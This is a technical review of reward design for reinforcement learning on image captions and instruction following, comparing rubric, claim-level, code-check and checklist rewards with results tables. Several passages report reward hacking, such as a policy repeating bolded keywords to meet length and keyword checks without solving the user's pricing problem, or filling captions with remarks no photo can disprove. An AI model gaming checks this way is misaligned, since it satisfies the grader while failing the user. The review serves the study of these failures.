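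Each criterion has a weight. Critical failures, such as misidentifying the main subject, count 3. Important gaps, such as a missing secondary object or an imprecise attribute, count 2, and minor points of detail or phrasing count 1. During training, a text-only judge with 7 billion parameters checks each rollout against the criteria, and the reward is the weighted share that it passes:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

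The judge doesn't need to see the image because the rubric contains the relevant facts. In one example, a photo shows a cake with an inscription, and the criterion quotes it. The judge only has to look for those words in the caption, and its instructions allow synonyms and different sentence structures.

Suppose the untrained policy describes the dog photo as "a brown dog jumps for a blue ball in a park". All five models' captions include a frisbee, four describe it as red, three include the bench, and one includes a collar. The rubric then has three criteria, one each for the frisbee, its color, and the bench. It omits the collar, which lacks a majority, and the brown dog and the park, which the policy already got right.

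| Rollout | Catches a frisbee (3) | Frisbee is red (2) | Mentions the bench (2) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A brown dog catches a red frisbee in a park" | Pass | Pass | Fail | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| "A brown dog catches a blue frisbee in front of a bench" | Pass | Fail | Pass | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| "A black dog catches a red frisbee in front of a bench" | Pass | Pass | Pass | 7/7 = 1.00 |

The caption with the black dog earns the full reward because no criterion covers the dog's colour. A rubric made only from past failures doesn't check what the policy used to get right, and a judge that can't see the photo won't detect the new mistake. Huang and colleagues write each rubric once, before training, because rewriting the rubrics as the policy changes would be much more expensive.

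This gap seems to have done little harm in practice. When GPT-5.4 scored captions from five anonymous sources, it found the least hallucination in those from the 7-billion-parameter RubiCap model. The other sources included a 32-billion-parameter model and a 72-billion-parameter one.

### How much the rubrics helped

Huang and colleagues evaluate captions with CapArena, a benchmark in which a judge model is given an image and picks the better of two captions. The 7-billion-parameter model beat its untrained version in 70.8 percent of comparisons after training on PixMoCap images, and in 64.4 percent after training on DenseFusion. The trained model's captions also won more than half of their comparisons with the datasets' own captions, and human annotators preferred them to the 72-billion-parameter model's captions 61 percent of the time.

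Most of the gain didn't require a rubric, since the holistic baseline reached 66.2 and 59.2 percent. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of using separate criteria. The rubrics contain knowledge from GPT-5 and Gemini, while the holistic judge was a 7-billion-parameter model with only the image. (A version of that judge with a reference did slightly better at this size, but at the smaller sizes it led to self-praise.)

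Other experiments help explain where the gain comes from. Replacing the small text-only judge with a 72-billion-parameter model that sees the image barely changed the win rate of a 3-billion-parameter policy (68.6 versus 68.4 percent). This supports the claim that well-written criteria are easy to check. Huang and colleagues also had the policy rewrite its captions to meet the rubrics, then fine-tuned it on the results. Trained this way, the 7-billion-parameter model won 65.8 percent of its comparisons, 5 percentage points less than with the rubrics as a reward.

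A fixed list of criteria for all images reached 55.6 percent, compared with 67.6 percent for a separate rubric for each image. But the fixed list covered clarity, conciseness, self-praise, and coherence and informativeness, not accuracy. A fixed list that included accuracy might have done much better.

Rubric training also preserved more of the model's other abilities. The 3-billion-parameter model's average score on nine general benchmarks fell from 77.6 to about 76 with rubrics, but with the holistic judge it fell to 71.3 after training on PixMoCap and 72.5 after training on DenseFusion.

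The 3-billion-parameter RubiCap model also won 62 percent of its comparisons with the CapRL model of the same size on PixMoCap images, and 59 percent on DenseFusion images. Both started from the same Qwen model. This is good evidence that people who want a readable description would prefer RubiCap's captions. But CapRL was trained to write captions that let a reader answer questions about the image, and CapArena doesn't measure how well captions do that.

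### Listing the differences from a reference

*ClaimDiff-RL* chooses what to check by comparing the policy's caption with a reference caption. A judge that sees the image lists the points on which the two differ, such as the number of chairs or the text on a menu. For each point, it checks both captions against the image and decides whether the policy's, the reference, both or neither is right. It then labels each error in either caption by type, such as a colour hallucination or an omitted detail, and by severity.

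A program turns these verdicts into one of two rewards. In the formulas below, D is the number of differences, w is the largest severity weight, and "errors" is the total severity weight of one side's errors.

relative reward = ½ − ½ × (policy's errors − reference's errors) / (w × D)

own-errors reward = 1 − policy's errors / (w × D)

The relative reward is above one half if the policy makes fewer or milder errors than the reference, while the own-errors reward ignores the reference's errors. If the judge finds no differences, both rewards take a fixed neutral value, since a full reward would favor short, noncommittal captions. Too many phrases like "possibly" or "might be" reduce the reward.

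This method can settle the case of the bakery awning, which a text-only judge couldn't. The photo shows a red awning, and the reference is "A woman walks past a bakery in the rain." Suppose every error has the largest severity weight. If the policy adds "with a red awning", the judge finds that the policy is right and the reference has an omission, so both rewards are 1. If the policy adds a green awning, the judge may find a colour error in the policy's caption and an omission in the reference. The relative reward is then 0.5 and the own-errors reward is 0.

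A caption that doesn't mention the awning doesn't differ from the reference, so it gets the neutral reward. If that is 0.5, the relative reward penalizes falsely mentioning an awning no more than omitting one, and the policy loses nothing by guessing. Under the own-errors reward, a wrong guess lowers the reward by as much as a right guess raises it. Real references are long enough that the judge will nearly always find other differences, but the relative reward should still encourage more guessing.

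### Fewer hallucinations or fewer omissions

*ClaimDiff-RL* provides a cleaner comparison with holistic scoring than *RubiCap* does, because every reward used the same judge, Gemini 3 Pro. The policy was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to imitate Gemini's captions. Reinforcement learning used 10,000 images with eight rollouts each. The table shows results on a public captioning benchmark.

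| Reward | Average F1 | F1 for counting objects |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 69.5 | 44.1 |
| Relative | 71.5 | 49.8 |
| Own errors | 69.3 | 45.6 |
| Holistic score, with a reference | 67.9 | 37.0 |
| Holistic score, no reference | 65.8 | 31.1 |

The holistic rewards made the captions worse on average. They reduced hallucinations, but partly by shortening the captions, which then omitted more. The relative reward improved on the starting model and beat Gemini at counting, 49.8 to 48.5. The own-errors reward left the average almost unchanged but steadily reduced hallucinations.

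The relative reward also did best on five benchmarks of questions about images. Imitating captions had cut the model's average from 66.9 to 58.2. Training with the relative reward raised it to 63.5, compared with 60.7 for the own-errors reward and 60.1 to 61.3 for the holistic scores. The own-errors reward therefore has no clear advantage over holistic scoring on this measure.

The severity weights let a developer choose between the two kinds of error. The next table shows average errors per caption on 160 images with human-written captions, after training with the relative reward and without the penalty for hedging.

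| Weights for mild, moderate and severe errors | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

From the first row to the last, the average caption has 0.86 fewer hallucinations and 0.43 more omissions. Of the three settings, the heaviest weights are best if an omission is less than 1.75 times as bad as a hallucination, equal weights are best if it is more than about 2.15 times as bad, and the middle setting is best in between. Someone making training data for an image generator might choose the heaviest weights, but someone describing a street to a blind pedestrian might choose lighter ones because omissions could matter more.

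### Half credit for details that the reference lacks

Gao and colleagues apply precision and recall to video captions. A vision-language model splits each caption into claims, checks each claim against the video, and matches the true ones with claims from a reference written by Gemini 3 Pro. A true claim gets full credit if the reference contains it and half credit if not, and a false claim gets none. Precision is the average credit per claim. A program computes both scores within each category of claim, combines them with 70 percent of the weight on precision, and applies a length penalty.

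Ignoring the categories, suppose the reference makes five claims about the dog and a caption repeats all of them. The caption's precision and recall are both 1. Adding the bench, which is real but absent from the reference, lowers precision to 5.5/6, or 0.92. Adding the invented child instead lowers it to 5/6, or 0.83. The true detail reduces the reward less than the false one, but the policy would still do better by adding neither. Gao and colleagues want this effect because it discourages padding a caption with trivial details.

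Extra details can help a caption that misses part of the reference. If the caption contains three of the reference's five claims, two true extra details raise its recall from 3/5 to 4/6. More extras don't raise it further, because the formula counts no more extras than the caption has omissions. Without that cap, the policy could raise its recall by adding correct but redundant details.

Gao and colleagues tested the parts of the reward by training the same fine-tuned model with different versions of the reward. These are the results on DREAM-1K, a benchmark that compares the events in a caption with those in a reference description.

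| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 31.4 | 38.8 | 34.7 |
| Holistic score | 36.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 |
| Plain precision and recall | 42.0 | 36.0 | 38.8 |
| Precision only, with half credit | 43.1 | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| Recall only, with half credit | 36.4 | 39.9 | 38.1 |
| Full reward | 48.2 | 36.3 | 41.4 |

The full reward did best, although its recall was lower than before reinforcement learning. Plain precision and recall over claims beat the holistic score by only 1.4 points of F1, and on a second benchmark its captions contradicted the video slightly more often (16.6 against 15.7 percent). The full reward lowered the rate of contradictions to 13.8 percent. Much of the improvement therefore came from how Gao and colleagues gave credit for the claims, rather than just from splitting the caption into claims.

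### Adding a score for the writing

A caption can be accurate and complete but unpleasant to read. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines precision and recall with a language model's score for the writing. A caption gets the writing score only if it is between half and twice as long as the reference.

They also count a claim towards precision only if it is true and a person can point to its subject in the image. Without the second condition, a policy can fill its captions with remarks such as "the scene evokes calm", which no photo can disprove. The 3-billion-parameter model trained without it did worse than the untrained model on all three of their benchmarks.

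Ye and colleagues then removed each reward in turn. In the table, DCScore measures how correct and complete a caption's claims are, and CaptionQA measures how well a text-only model can answer questions from the caption. CapArena scores here run from −100 to 100, where 0 means an even match.

| Rewards | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
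| All three | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| No precision | 41.2 | 73.6 | −13.8 | 163 |
| No recall | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 | 152 |
| No language score | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |

Without the language score, the captions became almost three times as long as before training. They scored higher on the two benchmarks that reward content but much lower in direct comparisons. This limits the case for judging claim by claim, because good writing isn't a claim that a judge can check against a photo. Ye and colleagues had to bring back a score for the whole caption, though only for its language.

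Removing recall made surprisingly little difference. The length rule may explain this, since a policy that must write at least half as much as the reference can't reach high precision by writing almost nothing.

The rewards also need to be combined carefully. GRPO normally adds them before it computes advantages, so a reward that varies little within a group has little influence. Suppose four captions have precisions of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 and recalls of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5. If the two rewards are added first, the fourth caption's advantage is −0.35, and the first caption's is the lowest. Normalizing precision and recall separately before adding them gives the fourth caption −1.73, the lowest in the group. Ye and colleagues normalize separately. When they added the rewards first, training made the model worse on all three benchmarks. But separate normalization can turn a small, accidental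 difference in precision into a large advantage.

Ye and colleagues also tested the released 3-billion-parameter models from *CapRL* and *RubiCap* and compared each with the Qwen model that all three methods started from.

| Model | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapRL | +5.3 | +12.6 | −16.6 |
| RubiCap | −0.3 | +1.1 | +4.5 |
| BalCapRL | +7.5 | +5.0 | +30.2 |

CapRL did best on the benchmark that most resembles its own reward, but its captions were 2.7 times as long as RubiCap's. RubiCap improved in direct comparisons but hardly at all on CaptionQA. When Huang and colleagues limited captions to 100 words, they found a much larger gain on CaptionQA, 9.5 points. The policy probably learned from the rubrics to choose the most important details when space is short, rather than to include more of them overall.

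### Checking the questions and the caption

In *CCCaption*, Tang and colleagues keep the question-answering reward of *CapRL*, which they call completeness, and add a reward for correctness. To score correctness, they split the caption into at most five smaller statements, and a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model scores how well the image supports each one. This can expose the invented child if one of those statements mentions the child.

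Each reward, used alone, lowered at least one measure of caption quality. Tang and colleagues tested their 2-billion-parameter policy on images containing text. Training only for correctness lowered the share of questions that a reader could answer from the captions from 50.2 to 40.5 percent, presumably because the policy learned to leave out text it might misread. Training only for completeness slightly lowered the captions' correctness score, from 82.3 to 81.9, and even reduced the share of answerable questions to 47.9 percent. Training with both rewards raised that share to 55.3 percent and correctness to 83.1.

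The effect on hallucination was small overall. Across nine datasets, the average correctness score rose from 70.2 to 70.6. This result is still useful because the policy described more without a drop in correctness.

### Shared mistakes and missing details

A rubric based on a majority view can repeat the majority's mistakes. If three of the five models in *RubiCap* call a terrier a spaniel, the rubric can require the word "spaniel", and a text-only judge will apply that requirement. The model that writes the rubric sees the photo, but its instructions define the majority view as the truth.

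If each model independently made a particular mistake 20 percent of the time, at least three of the five would make it together about 6 percent of the time. Real models share training data and tendencies, so their mistakes aren't independent. The committee in *RubiCap* includes two Qwen models, and the policy is also a Qwen model. The majority rule also excludes correct details that only one or two models mention, such as a small sign that only the strongest model can read.

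Even so, a larger committee worked better. The 3-billion-parameter policy's win rate was 58.2 percent with one captioning model, 65.2 percent with three and 67.6 percent with five, even though the last two models added were smaller and presumably weaker. Huang and colleagues conclude that the benefit of the extra perspectives outweighed any noise they added.

References raise a similar problem, because a judge tends to check what the reference mentions. *ClaimDiff-RL* tested this directly by having a judge examine the same captions with and without a human reference. The judge found 1.52 hallucinations and 0.80 omissions per caption with the reference, and 0.97 and 0.44 without it. Fewer omissions are to be expected, since the judge had no list of facts to compare with. But it could have checked every claim against the image without a reference, and it still reported about a third fewer hallucinations.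 If a reference draws the judge's attention to some errors, the judge is more likely to miss errors on subjects the reference doesn't mention.

A poor reference can be worse than none. When Ye and colleagues replaced references from GPT-5-mini with older ones from GPT-4V, their model's DCScore fell from 52.0 to 46.8, below the 51.8 it had reached without any recall reward.

### What the extra checks cost

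Most of the expense in *RubiCap* comes before training. Huang and colleagues paid about $628 for the captions and rubrics for 50,000 images, or 1.3 cents per image, and then ran the small judge on their own machines. They estimate that human captions for the same images would cost $5 to $10 each.

The other methods need a capable judge throughout training. *ClaimDiff-RL* uses 10,000 images with eight rollouts each, so one pass through the data requires 80,000 detailed comparisons by Gemini 3 Pro. Gao and colleagues use a 235-billion-parameter model to split, check and match the claims in 64,000 video captions per pass. They acknowledge that this workload limited how many judges and references they could try. A holistic judge only has to read the caption and return a number, and the reader in *CapRL* has just 3 billion parameters.

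### Choosing the weights

Claim-by-claim judging makes the trade-off between hallucinations and omissions visible, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each. Gao and colleagues give precision 70 percent of the weight. Ye and colleagues give precision a weight of 0.1 in their main experiments, and recall and language 0.3 each, because these weights produced better results.

Tang and colleagues give correctness 95 percent of the weight and completeness 5 percent. But GRPO responds to differences between rollouts, so each reward's influence also depends on how much its scores vary. If two captions score 0.97 and 0.95 for correctness, the weighted difference is 0.019. If they score 0.4 and 0.8 for completeness, it is 0.020. Because hallucinations are rare, correctness scores may vary so little that the two rewards have similar influence. This balance may shift during training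 as the spread of each score changes.

In *RubiCap*, the developers chose the weights 1, 2 and 3, but a language model decides which weight each gap gets. Equal weights lowered the win rate against the untrained model from 66.4 to 64.0 percent. That difference may be partly noise, since the standard setup scored between 66.4 and 69.0 percent in different experiments. Huang and colleagues' explanation is still plausible: if a missing bench lowers the reward as much as a misidentified dog, the policy may fix whichever is easier.

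## Instruction following: what code can check and what needs a judge

The criteria for judging a caption come from the photo, a reference or a developer's view of what matters. An instruction includes some of the criteria for judging the response, and code can check some of them.

Suppose a café has a photo of two baristas opening its doors at dawn, and someone asks for "an upbeat caption under 20 words, with the word 'sunrise', suitable for a company account". The request has four stated conditions and a fifth that most people would assume.

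| Condition | In the prompt? | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 words | Yes | Code |
| Contains "sunrise" | Yes | Code |
| Upbeat | Yes | A judge that reads the caption |
| Suitable for a company account | Yes | A judge, preferably one that knows the company |
| True of the photo | No | A judge with the photo or a good reference |

Even when code does the checking, a developer has to decide whether "#sunrise" counts as the word "sunrise" and whether a hyphenated word counts as one word or two.

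Four rollouts might look like this:

| Caption | Code conditions met | Upbeat and suitable | True of the photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sunrise, fresh coffee and a great team. Come and start your day with us!" | 2 of 2 | Yes | Yes |
| "Sunrise over the beach and the surf's up! Have a wonderful Monday, everyone." | 2 of 2 | Yes | No |
| "Sunrise sunrise sunrise." | 2 of 2 | No | Nothing false |
| "Good morning! Our doors are open, the coffee is hot and the whole team can't wait to see you today." | 0 of 2 | Yes | Yes |

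The last caption has exactly 20 words and leaves out "sunrise". If the reward is the share of code conditions met, the first three captions get 1 and the last gets 0. In GRPO, the first three then each have an advantage of 0.58 and the last has −1.73, so the update reinforces "Sunrise sunrise sunrise." as strongly as the good caption. The update rightly discourages the last caption, which ignores two explicit requests, but this reward can't rank the other three.

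### Code checks as a reward

IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, popularized this kind of check. It has 25 templates for constraints on the output, such as a word limit or a required keyword, and a short Python function tests each one. Strict accuracy is based on testing the response as written. Loose accuracy is based on also testing it with the first or last line and some formatting removed, so that an opening such as "Here's your caption:" doesn't make the response fail.

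By 2025, many models scored above 80 percent on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of these models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 templates. The paper introduces a second benchmark, IFBench, with 58 other constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, strong models at the time, scored below 50 percent on it.

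Pyatkin and colleagues also wrote 29 constraints for training and kept them separate from those in IFBench. Their method, IF-RLVR, takes ordinary requests and appends several constraints to each, drawn from the new list and from IFEval's. A list of known conflicts prevents contradictory combinations. GRPO then trains the policy with this reward:

reward = sum over constraints of (check result × multiplier × weight)

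With equal weights and multipliers, this is proportional to the number of constraints that the response meets.

An 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model improved from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. The IFBench result is more impressive because training didn't include those constraints. The model's score on IFBench's word-level constraints rose from 7.0 to 48.1.

Training on up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training on up to three, even though the IFEval prompts have no more than three. Policies trained on one range of numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, did worse on tests with limits of 1 to 20 than policies trained on the test range or a wider one.

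The same checks can also sort stored responses into good and bad ones for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of the two instead of scoring new rollouts. Starting from the same model, GRPO reached 89.7 on IFEval and DPO reached 79.7. On IFBench the scores were much closer, at 30.6 and 29.3, so the advantage of reinforcement learning was mostly on familiar constraints.

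*VerIF* (2025) gives a reason to expect reinforcement learning to improve instruction following. When two fine-tuned models had 64 attempts at each IFEval prompt, their success rates were more than 20 percent higher than with one attempt. The models could already write responses that met the constraints but often didn't, and GRPO can make such responses more likely.

### Meeting the constraints while answering worse

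A policy can learn to pass the code's checks while neglecting the user's request. In one example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a user asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize its profit. The prompt also requires the response to have at least 972 words, several unrelated keywords and some highlighted text. The trained model keeps repeating the keywords in bold and never solves the problem.

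Some loss of quality is unavoidable when the constraints are strange. For example, nobody can write a good tiramisu recipe without using any word twice. To measure the trade-off, Pyatkin and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to rate responses to the benchmark prompts without showing it the constraints. It rated the trained model lower than the model before training. This test is a little unfair to the trained model, since GPT-4.1 couldn't know why a response had an odd form.

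AlpacaEval 2 consists of ordinary requests, and a judge compares each response with one from another model. The trained model's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3, which suggests that the training made it worse at answering even when there was no strange constraint to meet. Its knowledge and reasoning declined much less, by about one point on grade-school mathematics and two on a broad test of knowledge.

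Pyatkin and colleagues then added a reward model, which scores how well the response answers the prompt. If V is the reward from the code checks and S is the reward model's score, the final reward is:

- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or less
- V if V is 0 or less

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. A response that meets no constraints can't earn the bonus, however good it is otherwise.

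| Benchmark | Before training | Code checks alone | Code checks and reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

The reward model restored most of the lost chat quality, but the policy kept less than half of its gain on IFEval and less than a quarter of its gain on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues call the loss in instruction following slight, which is fair for IFEval but not for IFBench. They evaluated this run after 1,100 steps, and longer training might have recovered more of the gain.

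### Constraints on responses about images

For images, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-IFEngine*, built a pipeline that combines 16 kinds of task with 32 kinds of constraint. One task is to write an upbeat Twitter caption for a photo. GPT-4o picks or writes tasks that suit each image, and a language model then adds constraints and checks them for conflicts.

The MM-IFEval benchmark has 400 prompts and uses three kinds of check. Code tests conditions such as "between 20 and 30 words". A judge reads the response on its own to decide whether it obeys an instruction such as avoiding any mention of colour. For tone, the judge compares the response to the full prompt with a response to the same prompt without the tone request.

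Comparing a caption with one written without the request suits the word "upbeat". Most captions of baristas at dawn would be fairly cheerful anyway, so a judge that reads only one caption can't easily tell whether the model followed the instruction. If the caption is no more upbeat than the one written without the request, the word made no difference. But the comparison would fail a model whose captions are always upbeat, even though the user would be satisfied.

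Ding and colleagues used their data for fine-tuning and DPO, not for reinforcement learning with a reward. For DPO, they generated the worse response in each pair after removing a third, two thirds or all of the constraints from the prompt, or after removing the image. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way gained 10.2 points on MM-IFEval and 12.3 on IFEval.

A team at Huawei took a stricter approach and removed the judge altogether. Xiao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *MM-IFEval-Pro*, use only constraints that code can test, with 52 types in Chinese and English. The code follows the conventions of each language. For example, it counts words in English and characters in Chinese. The training set has 13,547 prompts with an average of three constraints each, and the reward is the share that the response meets:

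reward = constraints met / all constraints

Before adding a prompt to the data, Xiao and colleagues have a vision-language model answer it, and they keep the prompt only if the response passes every check. This removes impossible combinations of instructions, but it must also remove some that are merely difficult.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-8B, before | After | InternVL3.5-8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
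| MM-IFEval-Pro | 78.7 | 89.3 | 64.6 | 87.6 |
| MM-IFEval, constraints on the output | 61.3 | 65.0 | 51.6 | 55.9 |
| MM-IFEval, questions about image details | 51 | 52 | 34 | 33 |
| MIA-Bench | 84.9 | 86.5 | 82.1 | 84.6 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 86.7 | 72.6 | 78.9 |

The gains are largest on the team's own benchmark, which uses the same types of constraint as the training data. On other benchmarks they are smaller but mostly consistent. Scores on questions about image details hardly changed, as expected with a reward based mostly on the form of the response.

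Both models improved on MIA-Bench, which relies on a judge, so there is no sign here of the large drop in quality that occurred with IF-RLVR. A learning rate one fifth as high or prompts with fewer constraints may have protected them. But MIA-Bench also tests instruction following, and Xiao and colleagues report no benchmark of ordinary conversation, so they could have missed a drop like the one on AlpacaEval 2.

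In one example, the prompt is to write a funny social media caption about a busy supermarket, with exactly four sentences of 5 to 20 characters each. After training, Qwen3-VL writes four short sentences. Code can count the sentences and characters, but it can't check whether the caption is funny or fits the picture.

For part of the data, the code also checks the content. Some images show a printed task, such as a request to classify a restaurant review, while the user asks the model to copy out the text. Untrained models often carry out the printed task instead. The developers generated the printed text, so the code can compare each response with it and accept any that differs by less than 10 percent of the characters. Other prompts ask for the position of an object in a particular format, and the code checks both. Unlike most requests about images, these have known answers that code can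 check.

### Constraints that depend on the image

Many constraints have little to do with the image, and *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* (2026) criticizes MM-IFEval for this. A model can often follow the text of an instruction without using the image, and the judge may then accept a response that contradicts the image, such as the caption about surfing.

One response to this problem is to choose the constraints after looking at the image. In *VISA* (2026), a model first examines each image and removes types of constraint that make no sense for it, such as a condition about the positions of several objects when the image is a close-up portrait. The model then proposes new types that suit the image, which a fixed list can't anticipate. Later rounds also consider which prompts the checks rejected and which were hard for the target model. For the café photo,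 such a system might add a requirement to mention what the baristas are doing. Such a requirement makes the instruction depend more on the image, but testing it usually requires a judge again.

*Vero* trains with both code-only and blended rewards. For the code-only part, Sarch and colleagues took images and prompts in equal shares from four collections and added 1 to 10 constraints to each prompt from the lists in IF-RLVR and *MM-IFEngine*. A large language model then rewrote the prompt and its constraints more naturally. The accuracy reward is the share of constraints met, so for these 16,667 prompts no part of the reward tests whether the response fits the picture. Training on the other caption datasets at the same time probably limits this problem, because a judge compares those responses with references.

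### Rubrics for the conditions that code can't test

A developer can give a judge more specific criteria for checking whether a caption is suitable for a company account. *RubiCap* uses such criteria to check the facts in a photo's caption, but most research on rubrics as rewards concerns text. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied rubrics to about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 scientific ones.

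A language model used a reference answer to write a rubric for each prompt. The criteria can be concrete. For a medical question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours, the rubric requires the response to recommend about 150 milliequivalents.

Each criterion has a label: essential, important, optional or pitfall. Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways to turn the criteria into a reward. In one, explicit aggregation, the judge checks the response against each criterion separately and a program computes the weighted share of criteria met, as in *RubiCap*. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, pitfalls 0.9, important criteria 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A response earns the weight of a pitfall by avoiding it. Exact match is the special case of a rubric with one criterion that a program can test.

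In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, with its labels, and gives the response one score from 1 to 10.

Suppose the rubric for the café has two essential criteria (upbeat, and suitable for the company), one important criterion (mentions the opening) and one pitfall (avoids claims that the photo contradicts). The caption about surfing meets only the two essential criteria, so its explicit reward is 2/3.6, or 0.56. Under implicit aggregation, a judge might decide that a caption about the wrong place is useless and give it a 2, which becomes a reward of 0.11. The explicit method is easier to inspect, but the implicit one lets the judge treat a single failure as decisive.

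Implicit aggregation did better overall, which complicates the case for separate verdicts, since the best version of the method still gave one holistic score. The method's benefit seems to come largely from writing down what to look for.

A smaller experiment by Gunjal and colleagues separates the value of the rubric from that of the reference. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with physician-written criteria, and tested it on 1,000 others. All the rubric rows use implicit aggregation.

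| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Holistic score, no reference | 23.9 |
| Holistic score, with a reference | 31.7 |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0 |
| Rubric that a model wrote with a reference | 35.9 |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8 |

A reference or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and the two together added 12. Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubric beat the holistic score with a reference by only 0.3 points, though they claim it was clearly better.

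In another experiment, covering more criteria helped more than weighting them carefully. The model scored 37.2 with the full rubrics, 38.8 without the importance labels, and 34.9 with only the essential criteria. It also did worse with a single list of general criteria for all prompts than with a separate rubric for each prompt.

In the main experiments, implicit rubrics beat the reference-free holistic score by up to 31 percent on HealthBench. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and that evaluation, which could inflate the gain. But performance also improved by about 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, where the result doesn't depend on a judge's scoring.

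### Full marks or partial credit

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics to assess instruction following. Its benchmark has 1,645 conversations, with prompts and criteria written by people. In one, a user asks for hiking suggestions, and the rubric covers the number of hikes, their order, the format of the headings and whether two trails from an earlier response were replaced. Code could test some of these conditions, but someone would have to write a program for each new request, whereas a judge can check them all using the rubric.

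The team at Meta trained one model to write rubrics and another, the verifier, to apply them. Before training, the verifier had an F1 of 0.515 against human verdicts. Fine-tuning on human explanations raised this to 0.656, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.728, about the same as o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The reward for reinforcement learning was the share of criteria on which the verifier agreed with a person. Code can check this agreement by comparing each verdict with a stored yes or no, even though judging a hike list is open-ended.

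With this verifier as the judge, the policy received a reward of 1 for meeting every criterion and 0 otherwise. He et al. also tried rewarding the share of criteria met, as *MM-IFEval-Pro* does, and an equal mix of the two rewards.

| Reward | Single request | Several turns | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All or nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
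| Share of criteria | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Equal mix | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 52.8 |

(The paper gives 55.7 as the average for the equal mix, which is the same as its score for single requests. The mean of the three columns is 52.8.)

All-or-nothing rewards did best on average, and He et al. suggest two reasons. The benchmark gives credit only for meeting every criterion, so this reward matches the test. Partial credit may also be noisier, because each doubtful verdict changes the reward a little. But partial credit did best on conversations with several turns and left the model worse than before on single requests. No obvious explanation covers both results, so the ranking remains uncertain.

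All-or-nothing rewards also work only if the policy sometimes succeeds. Suppose the policy meets each criterion 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. With seven criteria, it meets all of them in 21 percent of rollouts, and about 15 percent of groups of eight rollouts contain no success. With 20 criteria, 91 percent of groups contain no success, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. With partial credit, a response that meets 17 criteria still scores higher than one that meets 12.

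The gains outside AdvancedIF were modest. The trained model improved from 37.4 to 40.3 on another benchmark of long conversations and from 89.9 to 90.0 on IFEval, where it had little room to improve.

### Using code and a judge together

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, combine code checks and an LLM judge within each criterion. They had small models write responses of varying quality to 130,000 real user requests. For each request, a 72-billion-parameter model then wrote yes-or-no questions covering the ways a response could fail, and gave each question a weight from 0 to 100.

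The same large model scores a response on each question 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the average is the judge's score. If the model is confident that code can test the condition exactly, it also writes a program, whose verdict counts as 0 or 100. The final score for that question is the average of the judge's score and the program's. For example, if the question is "Is the caption under 20 words?" and the judge miscounts and gives a 25-word caption 90, the program gives it 0 and the final score is 45.

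A code check can pass a response that isn't what the user wanted, so it helps to average its score with a judge's, even though the judge's score is less certain. For example, when a user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, one response began with a few Spanish words and continued in fragments of English and Chinese. The code check gave it 100 and the judge gave it 0. A correct translation got 100 from the code check and 95.2 from the judge.

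Viswanathan and colleagues used the scores to pick pairs of responses for DPO. They kept the 40 percent of pairs with the largest difference on at least one question. The table compares the result with training on other scores. The "holistic judge" uses the same 72-billion-parameter model and 25 samples, but no checklist.

| Source of the scores | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
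|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Holistic judge | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklists | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

InFoBench and FollowBench test detailed instructions, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval consist of general requests. Checklists raised scores on all four, and raised the IFEval score from 77.3 to 78.6. The claim in the paper's title that checklists are better than reward models holds for detailed instructions, but the reward model did better on general requests, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval.

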